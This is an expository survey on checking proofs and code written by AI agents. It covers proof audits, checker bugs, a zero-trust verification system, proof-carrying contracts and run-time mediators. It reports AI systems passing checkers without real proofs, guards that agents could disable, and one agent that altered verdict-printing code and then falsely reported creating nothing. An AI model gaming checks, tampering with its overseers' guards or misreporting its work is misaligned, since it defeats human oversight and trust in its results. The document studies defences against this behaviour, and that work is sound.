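The reported costs leave out much of the human work. The $467 for curve25519-dalek covers only the successful run, not the contracts, the trusted library or the earlier runs from which Sun and colleagues learned which checks they needed. Philipp spent 150 euros on the agents' work on ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype, which also took about 16 hours of supervision. CompCert4Lean recorded 83.5 billion *tokens*, the units of text that language models process, and that count is incomplete. About 94 percent of the input was text the system had already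 processed and stored, which providers usually charge for at a lower rate.

Proof length varies without a clear pattern. The ANF proof is 47 percent longer than its template. The Lean version of CompCert has 2.6 times as many lines as the Rocq version, although the languages differ and the Lean count includes comments and blank lines. In the main curve25519-dalek run, the agent's proofs had about half as many lines as the human ones.

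Shorter proofs may be harder to maintain. In a related experiment across the whole curve25519-dalek library, the agent called the solver's nonlinear arithmetic 409 times, compared with 92 in the human proof. Nonlinear arithmetic on integers is undecidable, so the solver relies on rules of thumb and can run out of time on a large problem. The human proof breaks the multiplication of two long numbers into many small steps, so a failure shows which step went wrong. The agent's version gives the solver a larger problem, and when that fails, the error message may not identify the step. Sun and colleagues consider it an open question whether such proofs can keep up with changes to the library.

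An agent could also write a new proof after every change instead of repairing the old one. The best evidence for this comes from the second part of the CompCert4Lean study. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of running time to make compiled programs faster while preserving the compiler's correctness theorem. It produced 106 versions of the Lean compiler that passed all the proof checks. The chosen version added optimisations for path splitting, loop unrolling and instruction scheduling, each covered by a proof. Programs in a set of 29 tests ran in 11.7 percent less time than when compiled with the original CompCert, but compilation took about twice as long.

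Given the same time on the Rocq project, the model completed 40 versions but added no new optimisation with its own proof. Two other models added none in either language. The study made only one attempt per model and language, so it cannot separate the effect of Lean from luck or from differences in how the two projects organise their files.

These experiments also tested an easier kind of maintenance than most software needs, because the agent chose the changes and the correctness theorem stayed the same. If a new feature changes what a program should do, someone has to revise the specification before an agent can prove anything useful about the new version.

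## Accepting proofs from an AI producer

Proof-carrying code assumes that the producer may be hostile, so the 1996 design, in which the kernel itself computes the formula to be proved, would work unchanged with an AI producer. But most AI-written proofs are source files for a proof assistant or a program verifier, and one agent may have written the program, the definitions, the theorem and the proof. The consumer then has to check separately several things that the 1996 kernel could take for granted. These checks need care because AI systems rewarded for passing a checker have repeatedly passed without a real proof.

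### What a pass has to establish

| The consumer must confirm that | Main check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| the theorem is the intended one | compare it with a statement the consumer already holds | whether the consumer's own statement is right |
| nothing is assumed without proof | list every axiom the proof depends on | assumptions that are part of the theorem |
| the proof is about the code that will run | prove the theorem about the machine code or bytecode itself | whether the model matches the real machine |
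| the checker is sound | run a second, separately written checker | errors that both checkers share |

A file written for the Lean proof assistant can define its own notation and contain programs that run while Lean processes it, so a file that compiles without errors may not prove what a reader thinks it proves. *AXLE* (2026) describes a checking service that takes the producer's candidate file and a file containing the consumer's formal statement of the theorem, and rejects the candidate if its theorem differs from that statement.

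Lean's kernel checks proofs, but it can't check whether the consumer's statement is the right one. Claude Code helped write the Lean code for *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), and the researchers then compared the formal statements with their original results themselves. Software often has no original results to compare against. According to slides from Lean (2026), an AI system converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, if the output limit is large enough. A compressor and decompressor that both copied their input unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. The Lean version also passed zlib's test suite, which is separate evidence that it compresses data.

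To find unproved assumptions, a consumer can trace everything a proof depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second concerns sets built by treating related elements as equal, and the third allows picking an element from any non-empty type in a proof. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) presents a library of proofs about programs for the Ethereum blockchain. Its developers wrote a script that follows the dependencies of every definition and theorem and fails if it finds any other axiom. They did not rely on Lean's command for listing axioms because it can leave some out.

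An assumption can also appear as an explicit condition in the theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that turned one unproved premise into a hypothesis. This is legitimate, but an axiom audit doesn't flag it, so a reader has to notice that the theorem is now weaker, just as a consumer of Touchstone's array sum had to check its precondition.

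The Ethereum proofs are about the bytecode that runs on the blockchain, so they do not depend on a compiler. Most proofs in Lean are about Lean programs, which need a compiler and a run-time system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified zlib implementation with automatically generated inputs. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's run-time system, which the proof did not cover.

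The checker itself may be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The bug made Lean display a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked, while Anthropic's formal proof has 13 million lines. Running the same kernel again on the finished proof can catch steps that Lean skipped the first time, but not a bug in the kernel. A consumer can guard against kernel bugs by also checking the proof with a second implementation, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust.

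Lean's *Comparator* combines most of these checks. It builds the candidate in a sandbox, exports the proof, and checks it with Lean's kernel and, optionally, nanoda. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026), a number theory paper, used Comparator to confirm that its theorems matched separately written statements and used only the three standard axioms. Both kernels accepted the proofs. In a separate replay, Lean's kernel rechecked all 123,010 definitions and theorems that the results depend on.

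The tool is still new. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, thought such tools absolutely necessary for AI-written proofs but called the current version "at best" a beta. Two months later, in a Lean community discussion, Johan Commelin recommended it for checking AI-written proofs. *AXLE*'s service is faster and less strict, and its developers argue that the difference rarely matters for typical AI-generated proofs. That trade seems reasonable for filtering thousands of attempts, but not for finally deciding whether to run code from an untrusted producer.

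### A system that trusts none of its agents

Verifiers such as Verus usually give the consumer no proof to recheck, so a bug in Z3, the solver that Verus relies on, or in the translation of Rust code into solver queries could make a false claim pass. Philipp (2026) tried to remove that dependence in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. The paper is a November 2026 preprint, and Philipp, who also wrote the SPARK study, made the measurements himself.

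AI agents, almost all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every definition, proof and line of code. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no person reviewed the rest. Other agents also searched each specification for counterexamples. After this review the specification was *frozen*, meaning that the system refused changes from the agents implementing it. An agent that found a specification unworkable could report the conflict with evidence.

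For most kinds of certificate, the agents built two checkers from one definition in Isabelle. They proved in Isabelle that the checking rules were sound, and Isabelle generated a slow reference checker from those rules. Separate agents wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. Nobody proved that the copy matches the original, but reviewers compared the two texts, and tests ran both checkers on the same inputs.

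The checkers need certificates, so the agents modified Z3 to produce them. Suppose a query states that a = b, that p(a) is true and that p(b) is false. The certificate lists these three assumptions, derives from a = b that p(a) and p(b) have the same truth value, and reaches a contradiction in eight steps. As in an LRAT certificate, each step cites the earlier steps it uses. If Z3 cannot yet justify a step, it marks a hole, and any certificate that depends on a hole fails the check.

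Verus had verified the Rust checkers using Z3, the solver they were supposed to check. To avoid this circularity, the system also certified Z3's answers from those verifications and required the Isabelle checkers, which do not depend on Verus, to accept them too. For each query, a translation validator also recomputed the last step of Verus's translation and compared the result with what Verus had sent to Z3.

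Each verified program comes with a *trust manifest*, a list of what the consumer still has to trust, with a reason for each entry. The list includes unproved assumptions, the code that reads input files and the code that prints verdicts. A tool automatically compares the listed assumptions with those in the code and fails if they differ.

The system certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them. The other 16, which concerned machine words, went through a separate chain with only one checker. Certifying and validating the queries took 1,345 seconds, about as long as Verus took to verify the packages. But three of the packages were the checkers themselves, nine came from Philipp's own tutorial, and an agent had written the other eight to explore Verus's features. He acknowledges that certifying every query in these packages does not predict coverage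 of other people's code.

The system also handles *answer-set programming*, in which a program states rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them. Security analysts can use it to check whether any sequence of steps leads to an attack. As with SAT solvers, the answer "no attack exists" needs a certificate. The agents modified the solver clingo to produce certificates, and both checkers accepted 15,662 certificates, covering all but 31 of the runs whose options the format supported.

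### Bugs in solvers and checkers

Comparing existing tools with the verified checkers and other independent tests revealed soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers. On one query, Z3 reported that no subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} contains 0 and has a four-element union with itself, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} does. The answer-set solver clasp, part of clingo, reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed.

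One proof checker misread a number in a formula, wrongly found a contradiction, and accepted a "proof" that a solvable formula had no solution. This is more serious than a solver bug, because consumers use a checker so that they don't have to trust the solver.

The solver Sundance produced a valid proof for the wrong formula. Its input asserted x = 1, withdrew that assertion, and then asserted x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's checker for LRAT certificates correctly accepted the proof because the proof refutes the formula that came with it. A consumer therefore has to derive its own formula from the input, as the 1996 kernel did and the system's SMT checkers do.

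Philipp reported most of these defects to the tools' maintainers on 18 November 2026, and within three days some already had fixes.

### Where the defences failed

The agent that coordinated the work tested the defences by planting known defects in the system's files and recording which ones its automatic checks accepted.

| What the planted defect targeted | Planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after fixes |
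|---|---|---|---|
| The LRAT checker | 5 | 0 | not needed |
| The translation validator | 39 | 0 | not needed |
| Frozen specifications | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The search for unproved assumptions | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The tests | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The printed verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checker and the validator rejected every defect, but 36 of the 39 defects aimed at the validator came from its own test suite, so it was likely to do well on them. The surrounding tools, ordinary code that enforced the rules for agents, accepted 14 of 17 defects. No rule required anyone to run the validator, which ran only because the agents' instructions told them to run it.

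The printed-verdict case shows that the code around a proof also needs protection. Even when a checker correctly rejects a certificate, a few unproved lines of output code can still print "verified". The system now freezes that code as it freezes specifications. The first attempt at this fix failed against two new variants from an outside reviewer, so the zeros in the last column show only that the system stops these defects.

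The guards also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could disable them. Philipp leaves it to future work to move them out of the agents' reach. He had first planned to use autonomous attacking agents, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Before stopping, one altered the code that prints the verdict, then claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. A consumer should therefore inspect the files rather than rely on an agent's account of them.

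All the agents used models from one family, so agents that reviewed each other's work may have overlooked the same kinds of errors. The reviewers did find errors that the producing agents' tests had missed. The definitions behind the translation validator failed four of six reviews, although the validator had reported full success each time.

### Reading the specification

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. A person reviewed the specifications and their copies in Verus, which came to about 5,100 lines, or 4 percent. That is far less to review, but those lines are dense formal definitions, and no tool can confirm that they express what the person meant.

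The specification of the LRAT checker, for instance, allows the checker to accept a certificate only if the formula has no solution. A checker that rejected every certificate would satisfy it, and so would one that secretly sent its input to someone else. The process-table policy had a similar gap, which was harmless because the kernel only needed to protect its own memory. A consumer who depends on a program's results needs a stronger specification, which takes more work to write and review.

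Agents can help with the review by producing concrete cases for a person to judge. They can run the specification. Isabelle computed the answer sets of 958 small programs directly from the formal definition, and all of them matched clingo's. Agents can also change the program slightly and verify it again. If a changed version still passes, either the change makes no difference or the specification doesn't cover it. Philipp tried 492 such changes, and 396 made verification fail. Most of the others were harmless, such as a change that made a checker reject more certificates, but a few exposed the unprotected output code.

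Published standards can also be wrong. The standard for SMT solvers misplaces a parenthesis in its definition of one operation, so that definition cannot be read as written. Its definition of another, taken literally, gives different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs. The agents implemented what the standard presumably meant and recorded the difference. If they had followed the text literally, they would have produced wrong results with valid proofs.

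An English summary from the producer can't replace reading the formal text. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* notes that none of its own checks can test whether a sentence describes its theorem fairly. In Philipp's SPARK study, the agent wrote the specification and a person compared it with the published standard. This division of work is practical if a standard exists. Without one, the person who wants the program is usually the only one who can say whether the specification is right, and may be unable to read it.

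Careful review is easier to justify for a specification that many programs share than for one that covers a single program. A kernel's memory-safety policy, for example, applies to every program the kernel accepts, so experts can spend months reviewing it.

### Proofs for what AI systems do

Some researchers want proofs about much more than programs. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful AI systems that provably meet requirements set by people, and argued that AI would soon make the necessary proofs feasible. In 2024, David Dalrymple and others published the guaranteed safe AI framework, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier.

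*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that spend money or send documents. The agent works inside a system called the Airlock, which holds the credentials and is the agent's only channel to the outside. Every action the agent requests must come with a proof that the action complies with a contract. In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent, which may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

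Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the terms, and let D(s, s′) mean that the action, started in state s, could lead to state s′ at some point while it runs. The agent must prove, for every state s that satisfies the terms and matches what the agent can see:

(∃s′. D(s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′. D(s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

The second part requires every possible result to respect the contract. If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove this for a booking that costs at most €1,000 including fees, but not for one that costs €1,200. The first part rules out actions that the model doesn't cover, because the second part would be trivially true for them, with no results to check. The Airlock forms this statement itself and a small checker confirms the proof, so it doesn't matter whether the agent is careless, dishonest or manipulated by a malicious email. The theorems about the design are proved in Lean,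 but Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time or how much overhead the system adds.

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes replacing the logical proof with a short cryptographic one. He turns a rule into a polynomial that is zero if the rule holds and positive if it does not. For example, "the amount equals the invoice and the payee equals the supplier" becomes (amount − invoice)² + (payee − supplier)². "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if either factor is. The agent then supplies a cryptographic proof that the result is zero, which the receiver can check without seeing private data or repeating the computation. Gabbay outlines the design and leaves a practical implementation to later work. He also warns that a certificate does not show that the policy was wise or that the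 program translating it into polynomials was correct.

### Harms that no formula describes

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, while most of the harms people fear from AI happen in a physical world that nobody can model precisely enough. For example, a proof can establish that an email program sends at most ten messages, and only to addresses on a list. But whether a message deceives its reader can't be proved from the code alone, because it also depends on the reader and the facts.

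In Ciliberto and colleagues' approach, the contract names an expert for such judgements, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and both parties agree to accept its verdict. The hotel's rating comes from such an expert. The agent then proves that the recorded rating is at least 7. This does not prove that the hotel is good, because a hotel could write its description to win a high rating. The model of the world can also be wrong. A proof that the trip stays within €2,000 assumes that the payment provider will charge no more than that model allows.

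The contract also protects only what its parties thought to include. A flight booking and a hotel booking could each satisfy the terms but be for different dates. The contract doesn't protect anyone else, and Ciliberto and colleagues point out that reliable commitments could make threats more credible or help agents coordinate against outsiders. They would let institutions decide which contracts to permit.

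Dickson's objection is therefore strong against demanding a proof that everything an AI system produces is harmless. It is weaker where a computer already controls access to the resource, such as memory, files or a bank account, because the consumer can state the rule precisely and the proof needs only a modest model of the surroundings.

### Checking effects at run time

A consumer can also run unproved code and check what it tries to do. *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) considers device drivers that a language model writes afresh for each machine. Every new version would need a proof that covers the exact bits that run and relies on a complete model of the hardware. If any of these conditions fails, the failure goes undetected, and the driver may irreversibly overwrite a disk block.

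Their driver therefore has no access to the device. It proposes commands to a *mediator*, a small trusted program that carries out only those the specification allows. Suppose the kernel asks for a write to blocks 100 to 107, and the driver proposes a write of the same data starting at block 200. The memory hardware would allow this because the data comes from the permitted buffer and block 200 is a valid address. The mediator compares the proposed starting block with the one in the kernel's original request and rejects the command before it reaches the disk.

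The mediator stays the same when the driver changes, whereas a proof applies to a single version of the driver. Hu and colleagues don't claim that the mediator makes the trusted computing base smaller. A mistake in the specification would affect every driver. The mediator also can't make a driver do its work, and doesn't stop it from leaking secrets through its timing. A proof that a driver usually proposes correct commands would still be useful, because the device would then reject fewer of them and work more reliably.

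The method works only if the mediator can tell from each command what it is for. A disk write states its block, length and buffer, so the mediator can compare it with the request. In a file system, the same low-level write to a directory block might create a folder, delete one or corrupt the directory. A mediator that checked individual writes would have to reconstruct the file system's logic, so it has to check whole operations such as "create this folder" instead. Hu and colleagues present no implementation or measurements, only a position, so nobody yet knows how much approving commands one at a time would slow a fast disk.
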